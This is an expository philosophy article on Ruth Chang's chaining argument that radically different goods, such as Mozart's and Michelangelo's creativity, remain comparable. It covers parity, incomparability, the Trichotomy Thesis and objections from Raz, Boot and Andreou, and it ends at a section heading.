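# Chaining arguments for comparability between radically different goods

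## Comparability and the ways it can fail

The chaining argument is an argument in value theory that goods of very different kinds can be comparable in value even when neither is better and they are not equally good. It is due mainly to Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, whose standard example is whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Each seems more creative in some respects, and nothing obvious settles which was more creative overall. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) also gives more ordinary examples, such as comparing a career in accounting with one in skydiving, or an afternoon at the museum with a hike in the woods.

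Some philosophers conclude that radically different goods are incomparable. Whether they are right depends partly on what a comparison is and what counts as a failed one. Writers on the subject use the key words in conflicting ways.

### Better in what respect?

The claim that Mozart was better than Michelangelo is incomplete until it specifies a respect, such as chess, spelling or creating things. Comparisons that don't involve value also need a respect, since one stick can be greater than another in length or in mass but never just greater. Chang calls the respect in which two things are compared the covering consideration. "Better than" and "incomparable" therefore each take three terms, as in: X is better than Y with respect to V. In the *Introduction* to a collection of essays on incomparability, Chang (1997) attributes some familiar claims of incomparability to neglect of this point.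 People cite apples and oranges, or chalk and cheese, as pairs that can't be compared, but oranges are better than apples for preventing scurvy, and cheese is better than chalk as a housewarming present.

Most covering considerations have parts. Philosophical talent, for instance, includes originality, insight and clarity of thought. Something can be better in one part without being better overall. In Chang's example, the judge of a piano competition must award the prize for musical talent and gives it to Anastice because her phrasing was delightful. If Beatrice has more musical talent overall, Anastice's phrasing does not justify the judge's choice.

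Chang says that the covering consideration may be just a list, in answer to the worry that hard cases are hard because no overall consideration combines the parts. "Goodness as a career" could be a label for salary, the interest of the work, the company of colleagues and the time left for family. A particular career as a janitor may still be worse than a particular career as a philosopher with respect to that list. The covering consideration is required so that the same list stays in place through every step of an argument, and nobody compares two artists for creativity in one premise and for technical skill in the next. A list fixes which features count but not how much each counts, so requiring one doesn't assume that the comparison will succeed.

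Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, attributes to James Griffin, David Wiggins and Joseph Raz, among others, the view that a comparison needs no substantive covering consideration and that a bare heading such as "value" is enough. On that view, human life outranks a delicious dessert in the abstract, whatever the choice at hand. Chang objects with the case of an emergency-room doctor who could save lives for twenty hours a day but works sixteen and spends some of the remaining time on good meals. Chang argues that the doctor has made no mistake about value, so the ranking must depend on what matters in the particular choice. A defender of abstract rankings could reply that life does outrank dinner and that the doctor simply has no duty to produce as much value as possible. The dispute matters little for comparing Mozart and Michelangelo, since creativity is a clear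 enough covering consideration there.

### Incommensurable, incomparable, noncomparable

Two things are *incommensurable* when no common unit measures them both. The idea goes back to the Pythagoreans, who found that no ratio of whole numbers expresses the diagonal of a square whose side is one. In value theory, incommensurable goods lack a common cardinal scale, which can be either a ratio scale or an interval scale. A ratio scale, such as length in feet, has a true zero, so a two-foot stick is twice as long as a one-foot stick. An interval scale, such as degrees Fahrenheit, has meaningful differences but not meaningful ratios. For example, water boils 180 degrees above its freezing point, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. If creativity has neither kind of scale, it makes no sense to call Mozart 1.3 times as creative as Michelangelo, or twenty units more creative.

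People can rank goods that share no unit of measurement, and they often do. *Hard Choices* (Chang 2017) contrasts a helping of apple pie with a lifetime achievement. No unit measures how much each contributes to a person's well-being, but the achievement plainly contributes more.

Two things are *incomparable* with respect to some covering consideration when no positive value relation holds between them, meaning no relation that describes how they stand to one another rather than how they do not. This is a much stronger claim than saying that they lack a common unit of measurement. Incomparability is always relative to a covering consideration, so two paintings may be incomparable in beauty but comparable in market value.

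Two items are *noncomparable* when the covering consideration does not apply to both of them. The number five makes no sound, so it is neither more nor less beautiful to the ear than a Mozart concerto. The two are not incomparable in auditory beauty either, because incomparability requires that the consideration apply to both. Chang calls noncomparability a formal failure and incomparability a substantive one. A consideration can apply to something that does badly by it. An ugly building, for example, is still the sort of thing that could be beautiful. But "success in musical performance" does not apply to Michelangelo, who never gave a musical performance, so he and Mozart are noncomparable in that respect. Creativity applies to both men, so there is a real question about how they compare in creativity.

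In 1997 Chang held that the consideration must apply to both items, but in 2013 she held that it must apply to at least one. She had already noted that this makes little difference, because nobody deliberating about what to do has to choose between a number and a concerto on the basis of how they sound.

The distinction helps clarify some ambiguous claims. Someone who says that the samurai code of honour and the Protestant work ethic cannot be compared may mean that no consideration covers the intrinsic merits of both, in which case they are neither comparable nor incomparable in that respect. Or the speaker may mean that the two are incomparable, so that such a consideration exists, perhaps goodness as a moral code, but no positive relation holds between them with respect to it.

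Other philosophers use these words differently. Raz treats "incommensurable" and "incomparable" as synonyms. Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in *Incommensurable Values*, the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, call two things incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in *Value Incommensurability*, grant that Chang's usage is closer to the word's origin but use "incommensurability" as an umbrella term for every unconventional relation.

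### Positive relations and the Trichotomy Thesis

Two items are comparable if at least one positive relation holds between them, and incomparable if only negative ones do. Chang (2012), in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, explains "positive" by analogy with colour. Someone who learns that a thing is red knows its colour, but someone who learns that it is not red knows only one colour it lacks. Similarly, "better than", "at least as good as" and "much worse than" are positive relations, while "not better than", "neither better nor equally good" and "incomparable with" are negative.

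This is a gloss rather than an analysis. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, the notion has no clear definition, and philosophers rely on an intuitive grasp of it. Chang also explains the idea through differences in value. The difference between two equally good things is zero, which is still a quantity, but between two incomparable things there is no difference, not even zero.

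Nearly everyone has assumed that "better than", "worse than" and "equally good" are the only positive value relations. Chang calls this assumption the Trichotomy Thesis, which says that if two things are comparable, then one of them is better or they are equally good. Many philosophers build the assumption into their definitions, so that "incomparable" just means "neither better, nor worse, nor equally good". Under that definition, the thesis is true by stipulation, and anybody who proposes a further relation is misusing a word.

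Chang replies with an imagined dispute. A dichotomist recognises only "better than" and "worse than", and defines two things as incomparable when neither relation holds. The dichotomist must therefore call two indistinguishable prints from the same plate incomparable in beauty, since neither is more beautiful. A trichotomist objects that the dichotomist has overlooked a relation, since the prints are equally beautiful. If the two were only announcing how they intended to use a word, they would have nothing to disagree about. But they do disagree, and the dichotomist is wrong. So they must share a notion of comparability that does not specify the relations in advance, and disagree about which relations it includes. A tetrachotomist, who believes in a fourth relation, can then challenge the trichotomist in the same way.

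The thought experiment shows that the Trichotomy Thesis is a substantive claim, but gives no reason to think it false. The analogy is also imperfect, because everybody already knows what it is for two things to be equally good, while the fourth relation is unfamiliar and needs an argument. Some philosophers also hold that the logic of comparative words guarantees trichotomy. Even if they are right, it takes an argument to show that the thesis is true.

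Accepting inexact comparisons does not always mean denying the thesis either. Derek Parfit suggested that comparisons between unlike things, such as a poet and a novelist, can be rough, so that neither writer is worse and yet a slight improvement in one need not make that one better. On Chang's reading, Parfit keeps the three relations and adds a rough version of each, for six in all. Chang herself proposes a different kind of relation.

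### Partial and complete rankings

"Better than", "worse than" and "equally good" can all be defined using one relation, "at least as good as", written ≽. A is better than B (and B is worse than A) when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. They are equally good when both hold. A ranking, in the usual sense, is a relation of this kind that is reflexive (everything is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C).

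A ranking is *complete* if, for any two options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, meaning that one is better or the two are equally good. It is *partial* if at least one pair of options satisfies neither condition. Economists usually assume that a rational person's preferences are complete, though people often manage perfectly well without complete preferences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its discussion of preference logic.

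Ties and gaps are easy to confuse because in both cases neither option is better. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) illustrates the difference with two bundles of fruit, one with three apples and four oranges and the other with one apple and seven oranges. Whether a shopper is indifferent between the bundles or has a gap between them depends on the shopper's preferences, and the difference in kind between apples and oranges does not decide it.

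A complete ranking may contain ties, but in mathematics a "total order" is a complete ranking in which no two distinct options tie. *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017) gives an example with four options, where one comes first, two tie for the next place and one comes last. This ranking is complete but is not a total order, which would have to rank one of the two middle options above the other.

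Order theorists also use "incomparable" differently from Chang. They count any gap in the ranking as incomparability, while Chang counts a pair as incomparable only if no positive relation holds between the two options. If a fourth relation exists, then, two options may fall into a gap and still be comparable in Chang's sense. The two usages agree if the Trichotomy Thesis is true. The thesis does not by itself imply that any ranking is complete, since a person may accept it and still believe that many pairs are incomparable.

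### Four diagnoses of a hard comparison

Suppose a person has thought carefully about Mozart and Michelangelo and cannot truthfully say that either was more creative or that they were equally creative. Philosophers explain this difficulty in four main ways.

*Ignorance.* One of the two was more creative, or they were exactly equal, and people do not know which. Perhaps nobody could find out.

*Incomparability.* Nothing is hidden. None of the three relations holds, and no other positive relation holds either.

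*Vagueness.* "More creative than" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, and this is one of them. It is neither true nor false that Mozart was more creative, and the same goes for the other two relations.

*Parity.* Neither good is better than the other and they are not equally good, but they are still comparable because a fourth positive relation holds between them. Chang calls this relation being "on a par".

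Incommensurability is not on the list because, as noted above, a person can rank things without a common unit. Vagueness is awkward to place because Chang's definition of incomparability has changed. In 1997 she counted two items as incomparable if it was *not true* of any positive relation that it held between them, which includes cases where it is neither true nor false that a relation holds. Her 2012 definition requires that no positive relation hold, which distinguishes borderline cases of "better than" from cases where every relation clearly fails. *Parity versus Ignorance* likewise treats vagueness and incomparability as separate explanations of why hard decisions are hard.

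Chang (2022) concedes in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* that, of the four explanations, most writers on the subject favour indeterminacy, and vagueness in particular. She still favours parity. An interview with her in Cherwell (2026), an Oxford student newspaper, presented the choice between commercial law and philosophy as one between options on a par.

Believers in ignorance, incomparability and vagueness all tend to take the Trichotomy Thesis for granted. Believers in parity reject it, but they agree with incomparabilists that neither artist was more creative and that the two were not equally creative. The usual support for this shared claim is the small-improvement argument, which relies on the effect of making one of the two items slightly better. Believers in parity and incomparabilists disagree about whether any positive relation holds between the artists once "more creative", "less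 creative" and "equally creative" are ruled out, and the chaining argument addresses this question. It starts by comparing Mozart with a very bad sculptor, which almost nobody finds hard.

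## Comparing a poor instance of one good with an excellent instance of another

Chang calls something a *notable* instance of a value if it is an exceptionally fine example of it, and a *nominal* instance if it is an exceptionally poor one. Mozart and Michelangelo were notable instances of creativity. Chang invented Talentlessi, a very bad painter, as a nominal instance (later versions of the example use a sculptor). In 1997 Chang used the easy comparison between Mozart and Talentlessi against the most common argument for incomparability.

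### The argument from diversity

Defenders of the argument from diversity hold that some goods are so different that they share no basis for comparison. Thomas Nagel divides values into six types, including rights, utility and private commitments, and thinks this fragmentation explains why some dilemmas are genuine. Raz holds that novels and war films are incomparable because they belong to different genres. Other philosophers speak of separate scales or dimensions. On this view, the merits that made Mozart creative and those that made Michelangelo creative are too different in kind to be compared.

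Chang's reply has five steps:

1. Suppose that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable in creativity because their creative merits differ in kind.
2. Talentlessi had the same kinds of merit as Michelangelo, such as technical skill, but had them to a miserable degree.
3. Talentlessi's merits therefore differ in kind from Mozart's just as much as Michelangelo's do, so Mozart and Talentlessi must be incomparable too.
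4. But Mozart was more creative than Talentlessi.
5. So if Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable, the difference in kind is not enough to make them so.

Two goods may still be incomparable for a reason that includes their difference in kind. Similarly, striking a match is not enough to light it, since the match may be damp, but striking is part of why a dry match lights. An incomparabilist could say that two goods are incomparable when they differ in kind and neither is much better than the other.

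Chang expects a reply like this. She says that treating nominal-notable pairs as exceptions will probably be ad hoc, and that a finer account, based on how well each thing realises its value, would no longer rest on diversity. The charge of being ad hoc seems too quick, because a very wide gap in quality might well settle a comparison that a narrow gap would not. Her case is better against writers who cite only diversity. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, for example, says that having several scales makes some pairs incomparable and not others, but on Chang's reading he does not explain which pairs.

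In *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, her Oxford doctoral thesis, Chang (1997) similarly argues that two things can be comparable even if the abstract values they have are not, though people often infer otherwise. One philosopher's originality may be incomparable with another's insight, but the second philosopher may be so much worse in every other part of philosophical talent that the first is plainly more talented. The inference would hold if the two philosophers had no other merits, but real people usually have many. An incomparabilist therefore has to say something about the particular things being compared, not only about their values.

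Chang needs a further step to show that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, so she adds a series of painters from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last.

### Higher and lower goods

Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, credits the observation behind her argument to a 1977 article by James Griffin, and also refers readers to a 1972 article by the legal scholar Laurence Tribe. She cites them against the view that any instance of a higher kind of good, however slight, is better than any instance of a lower kind, however splendid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Griffin calls this relation between values "trumping".

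If friendship trumped wealth, even the most trivial friendship would be better than any fortune. Chang describes a banal friendship with the local butcher, which consists of exchanging slightly forced pleasantries. Having this friendship is better than not having it, but Chang does not think it is better than a million dollars' worth of goods. She also doubts that three seconds of human life are better than a lifetime of good food, or that the freedom to drink cranberry juice in public is better than a billion dollars' worth of goods. A reader may dispute some of these verdicts, but one correct verdict is enough to refute the claim that every instance of the higher kind of good is better than any instance of the lower.

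Believers in trumping and believers in the argument from diversity both infer how two particular things compare from the kinds they belong to. Nominal-notable pairs are counterexamples to both inferences.

### Friendship and a dollar

Friendship and money are a harder test, because Raz denies that they are comparable even when the friendship is close and the sum is tiny. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues from how people respond to an offer of money for giving up a friend. Most refuse, and are indignant that anybody thought they might accept. Raz holds that social conventions make these responses part of what friendship is. He notes that many people will move away from a friend for a better-paid job, and concludes that refusing a direct sale is a symbolic way of expressing high regard for friendship.

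Raz asks what belief about the two goods could give the refusal this meaning. It can't be the belief that friendship is worse than money or equally good. If it were the belief that friendship is better, people should be willing to *buy* friends, and Raz thinks they are not. Chang reads this as an argument by elimination, which leaves only the belief that friendship and money are incomparable. On Raz's view, anyone without that belief is incapable of friendship. Someone who says money matters more to him than friends makes no mistake, but he cannot have friends.

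Chang points out that comparing a friendship with a dollar means comparing it with what a dollar buys, such as two packs of bubble gum. It is hard to see how judging a friendship to be worth more than bubble gum could disqualify anyone from being a friend. She also imagines a person who has never considered whether friendship and money are comparable. If this person were willing to sell a friend for a dollar, that would show they did not understand friendship. But merely concluding that friendship and money are comparable would not show that all their past friendships had been something else.

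A further objection is that incomparability is symmetric. If friendship is incomparable with money, then money is equally incomparable with friendship, so the belief that they are incomparable does not favour either, whereas Raz needs a belief that expresses higher regard for friendship. When people call a great performance "incomparable", they mean that it is far better than the others. Chang concludes that Raz has mistaken what she calls emphatic betterness for incomparability. A close friendship is emphatically better than a sum of money if it is better and no larger sum would change that.

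She also answers the argument by elimination. A person may rank avoiding any direct exchange first, having the friendship second and having the money third. This person would refuse to sell or buy a friend while still believing that friendship is better than money. Raz admits that such a ranking fits people's choices but denies that it captures what they value.

The symmetry objection is the most serious, since it applies even if Raz has described people's responses correctly. Part of his view could still be true. Chang grants that a friend might be obliged not to weigh the friendship against cash when deciding what to do, and a friend could have that obligation even if the friendship is better. Raz would refuse to separate the obligation from the question of which good is better, because he thinks there is no truth about how the two goods compare apart from the point of view of people inside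 or outside the practice of friendship. But on that view friendship and money could be incomparable for one person and comparable for another, which is a much weaker claim than incomparabilists usually make.

### Does the comparison succeed only by definition?

Chang writes that "nominal-notable comparisons succeed by definition", but one could object that she assumes what she needs to prove. If "exceptionally fine" means fine among all creative things, then calling Mozart notable and Talentlessi nominal already places them on one scale, and an incomparabilist need not accept that such a scale exists. If it means fine for its kind, a notable item need not be more creative than a nominal one, since the best paper aeroplane ever folded may show less creativity than a weak symphony.

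The argument against diversity does not need the definitions of nominal and notable instances. It needs only the judgement that Mozart was more creative than Talentlessi, who botched every picture he painted. People accept that judgement before they have heard of the definitions. An incomparabilist could reject it, but doing so would be implausible.

Chang also uses these pairs to find out whether a covering consideration exists, and definitions cause more trouble for this use. Suppose someone can either avoid a small inconvenience or save a stranger from severe physical and emotional trauma. Saving the stranger is better, given both self-interest and morality, so Chang infers that some covering consideration includes both, even if it has no name. She then compares *War and Peace* with a pair of seersucker bell-bottoms, where only literary and sartorial merit matter. She thinks it makes no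 sense to call the novel better overall, and concludes that no covering consideration includes both merits and that the pair is therefore noncomparable.

If every nominal-notable pair that resists comparison counts as noncomparable, then no such pair can count as incomparable, and the claim that these comparisons always succeed cannot be refuted. The inference from a successful comparison to a nameless value behind it is also open to doubt. James Okapal, who criticises Chang's use of comprehensive values, is sympathetic to a rival view, derived from W. D. Ross, that people use judgement to balance conflicting principles. Someone who holds that view could agree that saving the stranger is better without accepting that a nameless value explains why. The comparison of Mozart with Talentlessi avoids both difficulties, because creativity plainly applies to each of them.

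### Adding a real trade-off

Martijn Boot (2009), in *Parity, Incomparability and Rationally Justified Choice*, objects that Talentlessi seems worse than Mozart in every respect. Such comparisons are easy, and an incomparabilist can accept them. Hard cases involve trade-offs, as when one artist has more originality and the other more technical skill. Boot thinks composing and painting may express the same creative merits in different forms, so a difference between art forms does not by itself create a trade-off.

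The strength of this objection depends on how one describes creativity. If composers and painters share the same creative merits, then Mozart and Michelangelo do not differ in kind as the argument from diversity requires. If their merits differ, then Talentlessi had at least a little of some merit, such as an eye for colour, that Mozart may have lacked. This creates a trade-off, but Boot could fairly reply that Talentlessi's advantage is too slight to matter. A better example would give the poor instance a substantial advantage.

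Chang gives an example of this sort about commuting. Taking the train is more relaxing than driving in one respect, because passengers don't have to worry about traffic. But if rickety tracks and rusty switches make the trains thoroughly unreliable, taking the train is clearly less relaxing overall.

Careers provide a similar case. Suppose that how good a career is depends on its salary and how pleasant its working conditions are. An archivist earns $50,000 a year, has good colleagues and finds the work absorbing. A call-centre agent earns $60,000 but spends every day taking abuse from strangers while a supervisor listens in. An extra $10,000 a year matters to most people at that level of pay, but it is still reasonable to judge that the archivist has the better career.

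Boot gives a further reply, about a career example of Chang's that also involves salary and working environment. The difference in salary may matter in absolute terms and still "pale into insignificance" beside the difference in working conditions. But the archivist and a banker who earns $250,000 in merely tolerable conditions each have a large advantage, and neither advantage makes the other look minor. Someone could therefore accept that the archivist's career is better than the call-centre agent's but hold that it is incomparable with the banker's. Boot finds a similar idea in Raz, which Donald Regan illustrates with whole lives. A highly successful life of one kind may be better than a modestly successful life of another, even if modestly successful lives of the two kinds are incomparable.

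Boot is right that an easy verdict about a lopsided pair does not by itself extend to an evenly matched one. But his explanation also counts against the argument from diversity. If $10,000 matters much less than the difference in working conditions, then amounts of two different goods can be compared by what they contribute to a career. Difference in kind therefore does not rule out comparison, and an incomparabilist has to explain why comparison fails when the advantages are more evenly matched.

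### Huge improvements

Nominal-notable comparisons are easy because the gap in quality is so wide. But in *Judging Without Scales*, a thesis on judicial reasoning, James Grant (2014) argues that in a range of cases it is reasonable, but also in a sense arbitrary, to decide either way. He says this range is wider than the idea of rough equality suggests, because even a large improvement to one option may not make it the uniquely correct choice.

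In *Incomparability and the Huge-Improvement Arguments*, Chrisoula Andreou (2021) considers whether huge improvements that fail to make one option better than another provide a better argument for incomparability than small ones do. Two careers might still be roughly comparable if a ten-dollar raise does not make one better than the other, but rough comparability looks much less plausible if even a huge improvement does not.

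Andreou answers the argument with a coarser kind of comparability. Two options may be comparable as both positive, both negative or both fairly neutral, even when none of the three standard relations holds between them. So if a huge improvement to one option fails to make it better than the other, that does not prove they are incomparable. But Chang's definition of comparability requires a relation between the options, and it is debatable whether "both positive" describes a relation or only a fact about each.

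Andreou thinks that some options may not fit even these broad categories. Her candidates have both a positive and a negative feature, and overall they are not positive, negative or fairly neutral. An example might be an expedition that leads to a great discovery but on which the explorer's closest friend dies. The abstract of a talk she gave at Stockholm University suggests that if there are any cases of incomparability, the interesting phenomenon lies within such an option rather than between it and the alternatives. Even then, she thinks that an option that resists classification need not be incomparable with another. Sceptics about incomparability can therefore keep their position, but that position matters less if comparability requires so little.

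## The chaining argument, step by step

An incomparabilist can agree that Mozart was more creative than Talentlessi and still deny that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. In her chaining argument, Ruth Chang imagines a series of sculptors from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, each slightly different from the last. She argues that no such small difference could make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart, so Michelangelo must be comparable with him too.

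### The premises

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, numbers the sculptors from Talentlessi (S₀) to Michelangelo (Sₙ).

1. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi (S₀) in creativity, because Mozart was more creative.
2. There is a chain of sculptors from S₀ to Sₙ in which each sculptor differs from the next by a small change in a single respect.
3. If Mozart is comparable with any sculptor in the chain, he is also comparable with the next one.
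4. So Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo (Sₙ).

The conclusion follows from repeating the same inference n times. Mozart is comparable with S₀, so he is comparable with S₁, so he is comparable with S₂, and so on until the chain reaches Michelangelo. This reasoning is valid for any finite number of steps. Elson treats Mozart's comparability with Talentlessi as uncontroversial, but thinks a critic might deny that the chain exists or that comparability carries over from each sculptor to the next.

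The third premise applies to this chain a general principle that Chang calls the Small Unidimensional Difference Principle, or the small-step principle for short. According to this principle, if two very different items are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable. Two items differ by such a change when they have exactly the same merits in the same ways, except that one is slightly better or worse in one of those merits.

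Chang does not define how small a change must be, and she doesn't need to, because smaller steps make the principle easier to believe and their only drawback is a longer chain. Most of the sculptors in the chain never lived, but possible sculptors work as well as actual ones because the principle concerns what a small change could do.

### The first few links

Suppose Talentlessi has an unsteady hand, a poor sense of proportion and few ideas. S₁ is exactly like him except that his hand is slightly steadier. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, and S₁ differs from Talentlessi by only one small change, so Mozart is comparable with S₁. S₂ is exactly like S₁ except that his sense of proportion is slightly better, so Mozart is comparable with S₂. S₃ is exactly like S₂ except that he has one more good idea, so Mozart is comparable with S₃. Different steps can change different merits, as long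 as no step changes more than one.

The small-step principle isn't needed for these early links, because anybody can see that Mozart was also more creative than S₁, S₂ and S₃. It starts to matter much further along, where the sculptors are good enough that people hesitate to call Mozart more creative. There it is the main reason to think that Mozart and the sculptor are still comparable.

A chain can also start from an item that is clearly better. In her Oxford thesis, Chang compares a career in corporate law with one in philosophy. The lawyer earns $100,000 a year, is unlikely to become a victim of crime and makes one important contribution to the economy. The philosopher earns $35,000, has a middling chance of avoiding crime and achieves a small philosophical insight of marginal importance. Chang asks the reader to suppose that neither career is better and that they are not equally good.

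Chang then describes a legal career that is clearly better than the philosopher's. This lawyer earns several million dollars a year, has almost no risk of being a victim of crime and single-handedly brings the country out of a recession. Reducing the salary, the safety and the economic contribution by small amounts, one at a time, leads back to the original legal career. If each reduction preserves comparability with the philosopher's career, the original legal career is comparable with it too. One could also reach this conclusion by starting with Chang's terrible legal career, which pays $7,000 a year for "due diligence at a drug-dealing corner in Detroit", and improving it in small steps. The argument needs only one item on the chain that is clearly comparable with the item outside it.

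A simpler example in the thesis varies only one merit. An eccentric millionaire offers someone $200 for the favourite old shoes they were wearing when they met their spouse. They judge that the shoes are neither better nor worse than $200. They also judge that the two are not equally good, since $201 would not be better than the shoes either. But $1,000 would clearly be better than the shoes. Suppose that the only relevant difference between the sums is how much financial security they provide. A chain from $1,000 to $200 in one-dollar steps has 800 links, and someone who holds that the shoes are incomparable with $200 must say that comparability ends somewhere along it.

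### Why Chang changed the wording

Chang first published the argument in 1997, as a supplement to her reply to the argument from diversity. Each painter in her chain is slightly better than the last with respect to creativity, having the same kinds of creative merit to a slightly higher standard. Chang thought that such a small improvement could not make a painter incomparable with Mozart. She concluded that if one item on such a chain is comparable with something else, every item on the chain is comparable with that thing. She added in a note that the differences between neighbours need not be only quantitative, so a painter's originality might improve in character as well as in amount.

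In 2002 Chang replaced the painters with sculptors and defined each step as a small change in a *single respect* of creativity. She no longer assumed that each sculptor is more creative overall than the one below him, because a gain in one respect does not always improve the whole, and a loss can improve it. Her example is a life identical to another except that it contains more pleasure. The more pleasant life may be worse, because too much pleasure can make a life unbalanced.

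Chang gives the theory behind this point in her thesis. She argues that values are "organic unities", meaning that how much one merit contributes depends on the merits that accompany it. She asks the reader to imagine giving the philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte the originality of Immanuel Kant. Fichte's other merits alone amount to a so-so philosophical talent, but with Kant's originality he comes close to the ideal. The same originality adds less to Kant, whose other merits already make him rather good. If merits interact in this way, one cannot tell whether a change improves the whole by looking at the changed merit alone.

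The thesis also includes an intermediate version of the argument. As in the 2002 version, each item differs from its neighbour in one merit, but Chang also assumes that improving that merit makes the item better overall. She acknowledges that this isn't always so, but replies that some items plausibly satisfy the assumption. By 2002 she had dropped it. For example, a sculptor's technique might be so polished that his work has become predictable, and making his technique slightly rougher might make him more creative. On the 1997 definition, a chain that runs down from Michelangelo could not include this step, because the rougher sculptor is not slightly less creative. The 2002 definition allows it, because it requires only a small change in one respect.

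The newer version therefore depends on how each sculptor relates to Mozart, and the sculptors need not form a ranking from least to most creative. Chang says in a footnote that, strictly speaking, neighbouring sculptors need not even be comparable with one another, although she thinks it very plausible that they are.

The new wording also explicitly excludes pairs whose large differences cancel out, since it requires neighbours to differ in a single respect. Two sculptors might be almost equally creative because one has much more skill and the other has much more originality. They would still be very different artists, so it would be less obvious that Mozart must be comparable with both if he is comparable with one.

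However, the 2002 version loses an advantage of the earlier one. In the 1997 version, each step made only a small difference to creativity, the respect in which Chang compares the artists. If merits interact, a small change in one might have a large effect on overall creativity, as when a comedian's timing becomes slightly worse and the jokes stop working. Chang can reply that even a large change in someone's creativity need not make that person incomparable with Mozart. She can also choose a chain that avoids such sudden effects, since she needs only one that works.

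### Why the argument does not assume transitivity

Chang would not need a chain if comparability were transitive, meaning that whenever A is comparable with B and B is comparable with C, A is comparable with C. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, and Talentlessi is comparable with Michelangelo, so it would follow directly that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo.

But comparability is not transitive in general. Consider pairs of numbers, and suppose that they compare according to the following rule:

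- One pair is better than another if it is at least as high in both places and higher in at least one.
- Two identical pairs are equally good.
- Otherwise, the two pairs are incomparable.

The pairs (10, 9) and (9, 10) are both better than (0, 0) because they are higher in both places, so each is comparable with (0, 0). But (10, 9) is higher than (9, 10) in the first place and lower in the second, so neither is better than the other. Since they are also not identical, they are incomparable under this rule.

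Chang describes the rule as a way to compare social outcomes without comparing one person's well-being with another's, which many economists since the 1930s have believed is impossible. The numbers then represent the well-being of two people. An outcome is better if somebody gains and nobody loses, but if one person gains and the other loses, the rule doesn't rank the outcomes.

The inference fails because calling two items "comparable" does not specify which is better. "Better than" is transitive, but if A and C are both better than B, nothing follows about how A and C compare. Mozart and Michelangelo are both better than Talentlessi, just as (10, 9) and (9, 10) are both better than (0, 0).

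If comparability had to be transitive, one could refute any claim that two items, such as two careers, are incomparable by describing a third that is worse than both. Incomparabilists are right to reject such an easy refutation. In her thesis, Chang says she believes that no bearers of value are incomparable. If she is right, comparability is trivially transitive, because all items that fall under a covering consideration are comparable with each other. But she could not assume this when arguing against people who think that some things are incomparable.

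The chaining argument relies on a different inference: if Mozart is comparable with one sculptor, and a second sculptor differs from the first by a small change in one respect, then Mozart is comparable with the second. The two sculptors must be very similar, not just comparable. Talentlessi and Michelangelo are comparable but far from similar, so the small-step principle does not allow a move from one to the other in a single step.

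Chang therefore assumes less than transitivity. If neighbouring sculptors are comparable, transitivity would imply that each step preserves comparability with Mozart, but the small-step principle does not imply transitivity. Chang uses the pairs (10, 9) and (9, 10) to show that the small-step principle fails under this same rule, and she restricts it to cases where one merit can be balanced against another.

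### Reasons to believe the small-step principle

Chang's main reason for believing the principle is that the alternative is very hard to believe. She supposes that a career in hang gliding and a career in corporate law are comparable. A tiny change to one of them, in just one respect, does not seem enough to make them incomparable.

The small-step principle is easier to accept once it is clear how little it rules out. Small changes often affect *which* relation holds between two items, and the principle allows this. If two bank accounts contain the same amount, adding a dollar to one makes it larger, but the accounts are comparable both before and after the change. The principle rules out only small changes that leave two items with no positive relation when there was one before.

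It is also especially strong against people who think incomparability comes from a difference in kind, since neighbouring sculptors have the same kinds of merit. Chang pressed this point in 1997 by asking how Mozart could be incomparable with Michelangelo but comparable with someone who differs from Michelangelo only by a series of small steps.

The principle has less force against an incomparabilist who thinks that comparison fails when two items differ in kind *and* neither is much better than the other. On this view, comparability should end somewhere in the chain, as the gap between Mozart and the sculptors narrows. Elson draws the sculptors along an arrow of increasing creativity. Those at the bottom are worse than Mozart, some possible sculptors at the top may be better than him, and none of the three familiar relations holds between him and those in a zone in the middle. An incomparabilist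 can describe everyone in this zone as incomparable with Mozart.

This picture also answers the question in Chang's thesis of how something could become incomparable with something else simply by getting better. A sculptor who starts out worse than Mozart and improves may stop being worse before he becomes better, and the incomparabilist says he is then incomparable. But the incomparabilist still has to explain the boundary of the zone. If it is sharp, a slightly steadier hand can be enough to make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart, which Chang finds incredible. If it is vague, the principle may seem true only because "comparable" is a vague word.

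Chang's other reason draws on her idea that comparable items, unlike incomparable ones, have an evaluative difference between them. She asks how changing one career very slightly could remove that difference, leaving not even a difference of zero. Given this account, she thinks the principle seems incontrovertible.

An analogy with distance helps explain this idea. Moving Glasgow a yard north would slightly change its distance from London, but could not leave the two cities with no distance between them.

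But the analogy assumes that both items always have a place in the same space. London and Glasgow do, wherever one moves them, but an incomparabilist denies that Mozart shares a space with every sculptor. A small change can also make a quantity undefined. For example, 1/x has a value for every number x except zero, so an arbitrarily small change in x can leave it without one. Evaluative differences may not behave this way, but the smallness of a change is not enough to prove that they don't.

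The appeal to evaluative differences adds less support than it seems to. In the thesis, Chang says that two items are comparable if and only if there is an evaluative difference between them. If so, the claim that a tiny change cannot remove the difference restates the small-step principle, and someone who doubts one will doubt the other for the same reasons. The appeal makes the principle more vivid, but most of the support still comes from the intuition about careers and artists.

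*Parity and Comparability* contains a more general objection, that Chang could be accused of begging the question by assuming the small-step principle. The charge has some force, because anyone who accepts that the chain exists and thinks that Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi but not with Michelangelo is already committed to rejecting the principle. But the same is true of the main premise in any valid argument for a disputed conclusion. The important question is whether people have reason to accept the principle before they see what it implies. Many seem to find it plausible when they consider a single step, which is some evidence for it, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether the same intuition is reliable over hundreds of steps.

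### Which relation holds

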